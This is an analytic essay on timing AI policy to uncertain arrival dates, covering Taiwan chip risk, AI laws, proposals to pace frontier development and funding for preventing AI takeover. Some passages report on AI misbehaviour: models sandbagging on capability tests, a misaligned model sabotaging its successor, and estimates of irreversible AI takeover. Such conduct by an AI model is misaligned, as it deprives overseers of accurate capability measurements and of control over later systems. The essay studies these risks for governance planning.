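At a constant 2%, almost half of the nine-year risk comes before the factory opens. If a disruption came in 2029, a factory finished in 2031 would still help with an arrival in 2035. But it would be harder to finish because, as Patel points out, chipmaking machines contain chips made in Taiwan.

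The expected arrival date changes the value of the insurance considerably. The early-leaning forecaster in the earlier example would put the chance that Taiwan is disrupted after the factory opens and before AI arrives at 3%, while the late-leaning forecaster would put it at about 10%.

The real risk probably changes over time. Rhodium Group considers the risk of a serious "gray-zone" escalation, meaning coercion short of open war, to be elevated while Trump is president, but gives no probability. The last row of the table illustrates such a pattern. The risk by 2035 is nearly the same as at a constant 2%, but the part that a new factory could cover is half as large. High risk in the next two years is therefore a stronger reason to finish the plants already under construction than to start new ones.

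Patel thinks that if Taiwan's chip production were lost entirely, Intel and Samsung could supply only 10 to 20 gigawatts of new AI chips a year by the end of the decade, instead of hundreds. Existing data centres would keep running, so a disruption in 2027 would do much less harm to an AI project that finished that year than to one that needed several more years of growth.

Patel's figure doesn't seem to include TSMC's factories abroad. Once TSMC completes everything it has announced, about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. If TSMC's lines for those chips produced all of the 200 gigawatts that the world's EUV machines could support, Arizona would preserve 60 gigawatts. That is an upper limit, since most of the factories there have no opening date and would have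 to operate without TSMC's engineers in Taiwan.

The loss could also be smaller than Patel assumes. Rhodium Group is watching for China to gain control of Taiwan's most valuable chip exports, which would leave the factories intact. China could then decide which customers got chips, and American companies might lose some of their supply or have to make political concessions to keep it. Even a few factories outside Taiwan would weaken that threat.

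Factories in allied countries can provide some insurance against losing Taiwan's chips sooner than new American factories can. TSMC's second factory in Japan is due to start making 3 nm chips in 2028, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A new American factory approved now would open at least a year later. But Japan is much closer to any fighting over Taiwan, so its factory is less certain to keep working.

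### Cost, age and private demand

American factories cost more to run than Taiwanese ones, but the difference looks affordable. TSMC's finance chief expects new factories abroad to lower the company's gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later (AllMind AI). TSMC's revenue is running at about $200 billion a year, so the cost would be $4 billion to $8 billion a year for all its new foreign factories. Its gross margin was 66% in the third quarter of 2026. The first Arizona factory is already contributing to profits, and its share of usable chips is similar to that in Taiwan.

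Another objection is that the factories will be outdated by the time they matter. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in 2022 and will begin making them in Arizona five years later. It plans to mass-produce A14, the generation after A16, in 2028, when its third Arizona factory will still be preparing to make 2 nm and A16 chips.

So far this delay has mattered little for AI, because AI chips have used older generations than phones. The second Arizona factory will open with the 3 nm process that Rubin uses. But Patel expects AI companies to be the first customers for A16, ahead of Apple, so a delay of several years will hurt AI chips more from then on. In 2035 a 3 nm factory will be making chips from a 13-year-old generation. That is a serious weakness in a race for the best chips, but it matters much less if Taiwan's factories have stopped and the alternative is no chips. TSMC can also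 upgrade old lines, and is already converting some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm.

The strongest objection to subsidies is that companies would build the factories anyway. In 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act set aside public money for American chip production. The government later proposed up to $6.6 billion in direct funding for TSMC (Design & Reuse, *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona*). That was about 10% of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend, and it is 2.5% of the current plan. The Act also gives chipmakers an investment tax credit, so total public support is larger.

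TSMC has added $200 billion to the plan since March 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce credits the latest $100 billion to the January trade deal with Taiwan, under which Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States (*Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). In the same release, Wei thanked the administration but said the investment was meant to meet strong demand from American customers.

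Demand explains much of the growth. TSMC raised its capital spending from about $41 billion in 2025 to at least $60 billion in 2026, and it is considering a site in Texas. But demand doesn't determine where TSMC makes its chips. Over the next few years it plans 13 new factories and packaging plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad. Left to itself, the company would probably put even more of them in Taiwan, where it builds faster and at lower cost.

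Some customers will themselves pay to depend less on Taiwan. Patel thinks Musk ordered Tesla's robot chips from Samsung's factory in Texas partly because of the risk to Taiwan. But no single customer would bear the world's full loss if Taiwan's chips were cut off, so companies will spend less on protection than their governments would want. That justifies governments paying the extra cost of building in the United States, but not paying for capacity that TSMC would build anyway.

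### What else would matter by 2035

Rhodium Group's August 2026 report describes two possible versions of 2035. In "Winning", the United States and its allies share production and markets, and each country specialises in what it does well. In "Game Over", every country tries to build its own technology, and China becomes the reliable, affordable supplier to much of the world. The report presents both as results of policy choices rather than predictions, and assigns them no probabilities.

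Both futures include chip factories, but these are useful only under certain conditions, one of which is having enough customers. In "Game Over", countries build duplicate factories and data centres that run below efficient levels because no single country has enough demand. American tariffs also make the United States an expensive place to manufacture. In "Winning", allied governments buy from each other's companies and avoid competing over subsidies. An American factory that serves allied customers is therefore a better investment than one that depends on the home market.

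New sources of materials take even longer to develop than factories take to build. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, and it makes most of the magnets in chipmaking machines. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop. A mine started now would open around the end of 2034, and an Arizona factory approved now would spend its first several years exposed to Chinese export limits.

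Electricity supply could limit how useful the chips are. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. That is more than twice the American figure, which implies that the United States could power less than 140 gigawatts. China's chips are less efficient, which reduces its advantage to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. Patel's 700 EUV machines could make enough chips in a single year to use more than 140 gigawatts, so American data centres might run short of power before they ran short of chips.

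Both scenarios assume that AI spreads gradually into factories, robots and networks. Rhodium Group mentions self-improving AI only as something to watch, though it says such AI could increase the American advantage in compute. The scenarios are therefore most useful for someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 or later. If it arrives in 2030, new rare earth mines and customers for robots will matter much less than the chips and power plants that already exist.

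### Factories or power

CEPA, a think tank that works on European and transatlantic policy, wants governments to focus on energy permits, transmission lines, packaging and memory. It notes that data centres can wait years for a grid connection. Patel worries less about power, because data centres and power supplies are much simpler to build than chip factories. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Power can be the limit in some places and not in others. Finished chips waiting for electricity would be an obvious sign that it is.

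A simple example shows how the date affects the choice. Suppose that a new factory is worth 1 if AI arrives after 2031 and nothing before. The same money spent on power and packaging is worth 1 if AI arrives between 2028 and 2031, but only a quarter as much later, because companies would have built most of it themselves by then. Neither helps with an arrival in 2027. The factory is the better choice if:

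0.75 × probability after 2031 > probability from 2028 to 2031

Ord's forecast gives about 75% to the later period and 20% to the earlier one, which makes the factory a much better choice than power and packaging. The case for the factory is even stronger under the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave about 45% to each period, which makes power and packaging the better choice.

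Neither choice helps if AI arrives in 2027, so the probability of that affects whether either is worth buying, but not which is better. Someone who accepts the top of the AI Futures Project's November range, 65% for TED-AI by the end of 2027, should therefore value both less. If they also place most of the remaining probability in the next few years, they should put power, packaging and the Arizona factories already under construction ahead of any new site.

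## Laws, regulators and measures to slow development

Governments can also require AI companies to disclose risks, submit to audits or slow down. These rules don't require building factories or machines, so most of their lead time is political. Legislators have to agree on a text, and companies then get months or years to comply.

A new law could do very little about AI in 2027, though existing laws, voluntary promises and emergency orders could still matter. If AI arrives in the 2030s, there is time to pass almost any law, and the greater danger is writing one for the wrong technology.

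### How long a law takes

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | Later duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2025–2026 session | July 2026 | January 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | February 2025 | High-risk uses: December 2027 and August 2028, instead of from August 2026 |
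| White House accord (voluntary) | | September 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | Minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

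The EU took the longest and has fallen behind its own schedule. It banned a few uses of AI in February 2025, and its requirements for developers of general-purpose models took effect that August. It then delayed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. By the end of 2027, all four laws will bind companies in some way, but the Illinois audits will not have begun and the first of the EU's high-risk rules will have applied for less than a month.

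A law that nobody has proposed yet would probably take effect too late if AI arrives by 2027. SB 53 took about 12 months from proposal to first duties, the RAISE Act 22 and the EU AI Act 46. A bill introduced in January 2027 would impose its first duties around January 2028 at California's pace, in November 2028 at New York's and in November 2030 at the EU's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also complains that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

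Congress could in principle move faster. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Parekh expects any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Voluntary agreements are quicker. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026, and the first deadline came three months later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to meet it. The deadline for auditors is a month before the one for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls. The accord's main weakness is that a company can ignore it without breaking the law, and the temptation to do so would be greatest when the company thought it was close to superintelligence.

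Emergency action can be faster still. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. So the government can act within the early window if it wants to. But taking a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one, and a three-week order won't change much by itself.

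Laws that are ready in time for 2027 may be out of date by 2035. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so they fall below the threshold unless California counts operations differently. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is ten times lower and should cover more of them. Over nine years, better algorithms will allow stronger models to fall below any fixed threshold, while cheaper chips will bring harmless models above it.

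### Three views on what to do before the date is known

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that everything he had publicly supported would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted independent organisations to test AI models, governments to track AI's effects on the economy, and AI companies to improve their security. He also favoured investment in electricity and chip factories. But he had begun to worry that powerful AI might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and thought these measures would then "almost certainly not" be enough.

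Events since then support him on both points. Independent testing has proved useful, since METR's October study of Anthropic gave outsiders their best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but the finding did not slow that research. Economic statistics would help even less in 2027, because an AI that works mainly inside one company's data centres may not affect those statistics until late in a takeoff. A chip factory approved today would not be open by 2027.

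Going further means taking measures that could look foolish later. One of Clark's examples is dramatising a particular misuse of AI so that politicians take notice. If the misuse doesn't happen soon, they may ignore the next warning. Dramatising the misuse might also give someone the idea. Such a campaign could help if AI arrives in 2027, but could make politicians harder to persuade if AI arrives in 2035.

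Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more wary of acting early. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he guesses that transformative AI will first appear between 2029 and 2035. He means systems that, unlike the models of 2025, can pursue goals over long periods and keep learning from experience. He wouldn't be very surprised if they came much sooner, and he wouldn't be surprised at all if they came much later.

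Ball wants more confidence in a forecast before recommending a costly law than before making a personal decision, because laws lock in their writers' assumptions. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because models could not yet reason well enough to worry him. He says the bill's fixed computing thresholds were obsolete before the governor vetoed it. He promised to change his mind if models learned to reflect and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI's o1 convinced him that they had, and a year later he supported SB 53, another California bill.

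His approach avoided a bad threshold, but it shows how long waiting for evidence can take. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about 16 months later. That delay would be acceptable if dangerous systems came several years after the first warning, but far too long in a takeoff that lasted a year. One reader of Ball's essay also warned that AI politics may become so bitter while officials wait for certainty that good laws can no longer pass.

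In the meantime, Ball supports measures that are useful whatever happens, and wants to lay foundations for the institutions that transformative AI might require. He objects to designing those institutions in detail around systems that nobody has seen. That seems right if transformative AI arrives in the middle window, especially in its second half. If it arrives by 2027, his position leaves governments with little more than SB 53 and whatever they can do by emergency order.

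In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because people and organisations change slowly even when technology improves quickly. They therefore want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb shocks from AI whatever form they take, for example through stronger defences against hacking. They distrust policies that concentrate AI in a few hands to keep it safe, since one failure could then do enormous damage.

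Resilience is an excellent investment if AI arrives in the late window, and a good one in the middle window. It has some value even in 2027, because a hospital that fixes its software this month is safer next month. The argument is weakest where it infers from slow diffusion that there is plenty of time. AI can transform AI research before it reaches most hospitals and law firms, because AI companies don't need anyone else's permission to use their own models. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names this as the main disagreement. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which limits observed in today's systems would no longer be a guide. METR's October findings make such self-improvement more plausible, though they don't show how far it will go.

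Clark, Ball, and Narayanan and Kapoor can all support transparency, which imposes little burden. They disagree about measures that impose heavy burdens before anyone has seen the danger, most clearly about slowing AI down.

### Plan A and its calendar

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its answer to *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* describes a future that the group recommends rather than one it predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence for ever, but they can slow it down until the world is ready.

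The two governments reach a deal in 2029 that bans AI systems from designing their own successors without human oversight. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then pause until 2040 while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Even with these limits, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

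Verification is the main difficulty. The plan would make all AI research public so that neither country could hide a breakthrough, and would alter data centres so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. It also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", to stop either side from racing ahead with stockpiled chips if the agreement collapsed.

The timetable suits AI arriving in the early 2030s. If AI arrives later, a ceiling at the level of top human experts would have little effect until AI approached it, although inspections and published research would have drawbacks from the start. However, if the AI Futures Project's own November forecast for TED-AI is right, a deal signed in 2029 could easily come too late.

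Lifland's advice is therefore more urgent now. He wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China still refused a deal, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He believes making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, much longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic policy cannot achieve it.

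### Slowing American companies alone

A domestic slowdown could start sooner than an international one, because only one government has to agree. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to "pace" AI development, meaning to delay when AI reaches a given level of ability.

The simplest way to slow AI development is a temporary pause on training. A government could require AI companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. The companies would keep most of their revenue, and the pause could begin with almost no preparation. It would not stop human researchers from finding more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

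A longer-lasting rule would divide each company's computing power between uses. For example, at least 70% might go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from ordinary AI research, so the proposal would require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. If a company used its safety share to improve its models, its rivals could then copy that research.

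The government could restrict which models companies use for AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each new model before companies used it to help build the next one. The rule would also delay any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage its successor. It slows progress most if takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development should expect it to cause little slowdown.

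The most ambitious option is a legal limit on the risk each company creates. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that risk, and the government would require the company to keep it below a threshold. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a takeoff that, at full speed, would go from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It thinks regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month.

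A fixed monthly limit on risk allows a higher total risk if takeoff is slower, because the risk has longer to add up. If the risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a total of 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30. Keeping the total at 40% over 30 months would require a monthly limit of just under 0.6% per company. Assessors would need to measure very small differences in a danger nobody has experienced.

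All four options face the objection that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. Better security could increase the lead, since with today's security a rival might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it.

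*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, that compute will supply more researchers and experiments, so American companies could make up time lost to a slowdown. He considers three ways this could fail: China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. A government that plans to slow its own companies therefore has an extra reason to enforce its chip rules.

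### Six weeks at one company

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, while it improves its security and alignment work. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

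*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A day later, Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both figures can be right. The training run starts six weeks later, but AI becomes dangerous only two to three days later, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The second delay is much shorter because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving algorithms with the models they already have, so the January run can use methods that did not exist in November and should produce a better model than the earlier run would have.

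The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers in the meantime. Suppose it would make overall progress 6% faster than the current model does. Researchers would then lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days (42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5).

Six weeks still helps protect the new model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, because Anthropic can work on security before the weights exist. It is also a real sacrifice in a commercial race. But the rest of the world gets only a few extra days to prepare, and perhaps none if another company reaches dangerous capabilities first.

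Amodei's other proposal, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each stronger model in AI research, would slow development more. The wait would apply to every new model, and each late model would also delay the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the effect would still be modest because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

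Restricting computing power is a stronger measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use their chips, let an auditor check the records, and then use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, an unrestricted company uses 64% for this purpose.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
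|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
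| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The fast phase of takeoff | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates agree partly because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other estimates come from the project itself. If that model overestimates how much AI speeds up research, it probably also overestimates the benefit of keeping new AI models away from researchers.

A panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that governments or companies will deliberately delay TED-AI by a year or more. Such a delay would move a 2027 arrival to 2028 or later. The panel's estimate is close to the 20% chance of a slowdown assumed in the earlier calculations. Oscar calculates in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that adding the panel's full forecast to the AI Futures Project's dates makes the median date for TED-AI seven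 to nine months later.

### When a year is worth most

A year of delay helps only if people use it well, and how much they can do depends on the AI they have to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying those models for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine of insight and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

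The AI Futures Project goes further, arguing that time is most valuable late in a takeoff, when rushing is most dangerous and the available AI is good enough to help with alignment and government. A fixed cap on research compute is poorly suited to this because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. Waiting periods have more effect later. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, so that progress slows immediately and stays slower once AI does most of the research.

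The best time to slow AI development depends more on AI's abilities than on the date. If TED-AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, a one-year pause now would roughly double the time left to prepare. If it would otherwise arrive at the end of 2035, the same pause would add only about 11%, and researchers would spend the extra year studying systems that might have little in common with the dangerous ones.

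A pause that comes too early would also do harm. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. On the very generous assumption that transformative AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to that many more deaths, whether AI was due in 2027 or 2035.

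How much a pause would reduce the risk matters at least as much as when AI arrives. Suppose that a year's pause in 2027 would cut the chance of AI killing everyone by five percentage points if AI was about to arrive, and by nothing if it was years away. The pause would then save more lives than it lost if the chance of imminent arrival was above 15% (0.75 ÷ 5). Ord's forecast for 2027 is below that, and the AI Futures Project's is well above it. If the pause instead cut the chance of AI takeover by 35 percentage points, the improvement in the project's example, and takeover would kill everyone, the threshold would fall to about 2%.

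That calculation leaves out China. If the United States can pause for only about a year without losing its lead over China, a pause in 2027 could use up time that would have been more valuable in 2034. The lead might recover during seven years of normal competition, and even without a pause, it might disappear for other reasons before anyone could use it. A verified agreement with China would largely avoid this problem, because both countries would slow down together.

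An early pause also has some lasting benefits, because regulators would learn how to run one and a second might be easier to impose. In August, some members of the AI Futures Project thought aggressive slowing would clearly do good immediately, while others thought its effect would be neutral or slightly positive. All of them supported a moderate trial, such as requiring companies to spend 5% to 20% of their compute on published safety research.

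### Rules that wait for a capability

If abilities matter more than the calendar, a law could take effect when AI reaches a specified ability instead of on a set date. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, whenever that arrives. In August, its members' median forecasts for the milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. A law triggered by the Automated Coder would cost companies little until it took effect, which would be in 2027 if the earliest median was right, or not until 2035 if all the medians were far too early.

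The rule works only if there is enough time after the trigger:

time from trigger to danger > time to recognise the trigger + time to decide + time to enforce the rule

Suppose the Automated Coder arrives 18 months before TED-AI, and officials need three months to agree that the Automated Coder exists. If they then start writing a law, and it takes 12 months to bind, as SB 53 did, it will take effect three months before TED-AI. If the law already exists and trained auditors can enforce it within a month, it will take effect 14 months before. If the gap were only six months, the existing law would take effect two months before TED-AI and the new law nine months after it.

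Recognising the trigger may be difficult. Companies could train their models to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by retraining a model on such tasks to reveal its true ability, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of cheating. But the milestone is defined by whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, and there is no agreed test for that. AI may have reached a more dangerous milestone by the time everyone agrees that this one has passed.

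Many proposals instead use a judgement about risk as the trigger. A company would have to convince independent auditors that a model was safe, and stop if it failed. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than the driver expects. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would rely on disputed judgements while under pressure to approve. A sudden halt would leave little time to negotiate with China. Thieves could also steal research from a company whose released models had all passed.

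Amodei and Lifland both think governments should be able to block a model's release, and its use inside the company, if the risk is unacceptable. Lifland expects bitter arguments over how this power is used, but supports it because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. They disagree mainly about whether to rely on this power, as Lifland would restrict research compute now, without waiting for a model to fail a test.

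*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to hold back AI and the ability to judge its risks as separate requirements for safe development. A rule that takes effect when AI reaches a given capability makes restraint depend on judging risk. If governments are better at restricting chips than at measuring danger, they should prefer a rule that starts on a fixed date, even if the date is somewhat too early.

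A waiting period avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a date or a danger threshold. A 60-day wait has little effect while new models are only slightly more useful for research than old ones, and its effect grows as the differences do. The government could adopt it in 2027 and leave it in place until 2035 with modest drawbacks. Someone would still have to decide which models are significantly stronger and what counts as research, and the 60-day version gains only about four months.

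Even with the best trigger, someone must still choose a date by which to be ready. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and warns that governments may adopt a flawed version if no good one exists when they need it. *Pacing the Frontier*, now signed by 1,386 employees, likewise asks for the tools to slow down rather than a slowdown itself.

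The cheapest tool is a reliable record of what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction, including a waiting period, needs one, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Companies and auditors could start keeping such records in 2027. The records would be useful if AI arrived that year and would cost little if it didn't. Devices that could verify a treaty with China will take longer to develop, so a government that wants the option of a deal in 2029 has to start paying for them well before any capability trigger is met.

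## Money and people for AI safety

Chip bans, factories and laws all depend on governments, but private donors and researchers can act on their own, and donors can act fast. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The estimates for 11 funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* total roughly $0.5 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though they may count some grants twice.

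Training new AI safety researchers takes longer than funding existing ones. A grant to an established laboratory could still help if AI arrives in 2027, but someone who starts a doctorate now would finish too late. If AI arrives in 2035, the doctorate might do more good than the grant. Donors and researchers therefore have to decide which arrival date to prepare for.

### Preventing a takeover or improving what follows

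Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), also published as *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, compares what the same effort would achieve in three scenarios, setting aside how likely each one is. In each scenario, AI research becomes fully automated by the end of the year shown.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | Very probably the US | Probably the US, possibly China | US or China, about equally likely |
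| Takeoff | Fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Society | Much like today's, with no binding treaties on AI | Has lived with AI for a decade | Has AI built deeply into the economy |
| AI safety field | Rich, but can't spend most of its money in time | Has had time to grow | Has 20 more years of understanding, but perhaps few good uses for its money |

Some strategies clearly suit one date. Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are most useful if advanced AI arrives by 2027. Teaching high-school students about AI risk, supporting candidates for junior political office and building up AI safety research in China need more time to have an effect.

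For other work, the note distinguishes two ways of doing good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The other is to make the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

value of preventing takeover = cut in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

value of improving the future = increase in that value × probability of avoiding takeover

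Because either an AI takeover or a dictatorship could ruin the future, preventing one achieves less if the other is likely to happen.

Forethought thinks AI takeover is probably less likely if AI arrives later, because the field will have grown and a slower takeoff would give people more time to use weaker, trusted AI to check stronger AI. However, today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, which is a reason to think earlier arrival could be safer. Forethought's note tentatively advises people who want to improve how the future goes if AI doesn't take over to plan for AI arriving around 2045. Forethought is unsure whether these people could improve that future more by then, because they would know more but probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

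### What a future without takeover is worth

In their note, Mia and Will each estimated the value of avoiding takeover at the three dates, on a scale where 0 is a future under AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. They multiplied the probabilities of avoiding four other failures, with each probability assuming that the failures above it in the table are avoided.

| Probability of | Mia: 2027 | Mia: 2035 | Mia: 2045 | Will: 2027 | Will: 2035 | Will: 2045 |
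|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding bad moral reasoning or failed compromises between groups | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
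| **Published value** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's value for 2035 is 29% higher than her value for 2027 (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and Will's is 54% higher. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should give priority to the 2027 scenario only if they could cut risk there by more than 1.29 points on Mia's figures, or 1.54 on Will's. Will's values are three to five times lower than Mia's, but this doesn't affect the thresholds, which depend only on the ratio between each person's values for the two dates.

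Mia's published value for 2045 appears to be wrong, because her factors multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With that correction, her value for 2035 is about 75% higher than for 2045, rather than 93% higher, and 2035 is still the best of the three dates.

The rule also treats the dates as equally likely. If 2027 is half as likely as 2035, the thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points. If 2027 is twice as likely, they fall to about 0.65 and 0.77, so a person could reasonably focus on 2027 even if they would achieve less in that scenario. In the AI Futures Project's update, every author's November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 2027, which is close to the note's early scenario. For people who share that forecast, the probabilities of the two dates matter more than the difference in value.

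Mia and Will don't trust their numbers much. They describe several inputs as "illegible guesses" and think their simplifying assumptions are too strong. They had expected the value to be highest for late arrival, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They consider the ranking less important than the general idea that the benefit of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

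### How China and coups affect the estimate

Mia estimates the risk of extreme concentration of power by considering which country might gain a decisive lead, meaning enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else. She puts the risk that a tiny group ends up in control at about 50% if China gains such a lead, and says the risk depends on the date if the United States does.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
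|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive Chinese lead | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of a decisive American lead | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of a coup if the US leads | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Resulting risk from China | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Resulting risk from the US | 19% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Total risk | 24% | 21% | 27% |

The falling American risk and the rising Chinese risk nearly cancel out, so this factor changes little between dates. But the threshold still depends a good deal on each input. If the risk of an American coup were 10% in 2027, as it is in 2035, Mia's threshold for prioritizing 2027 would fall from 29% to about 15%.

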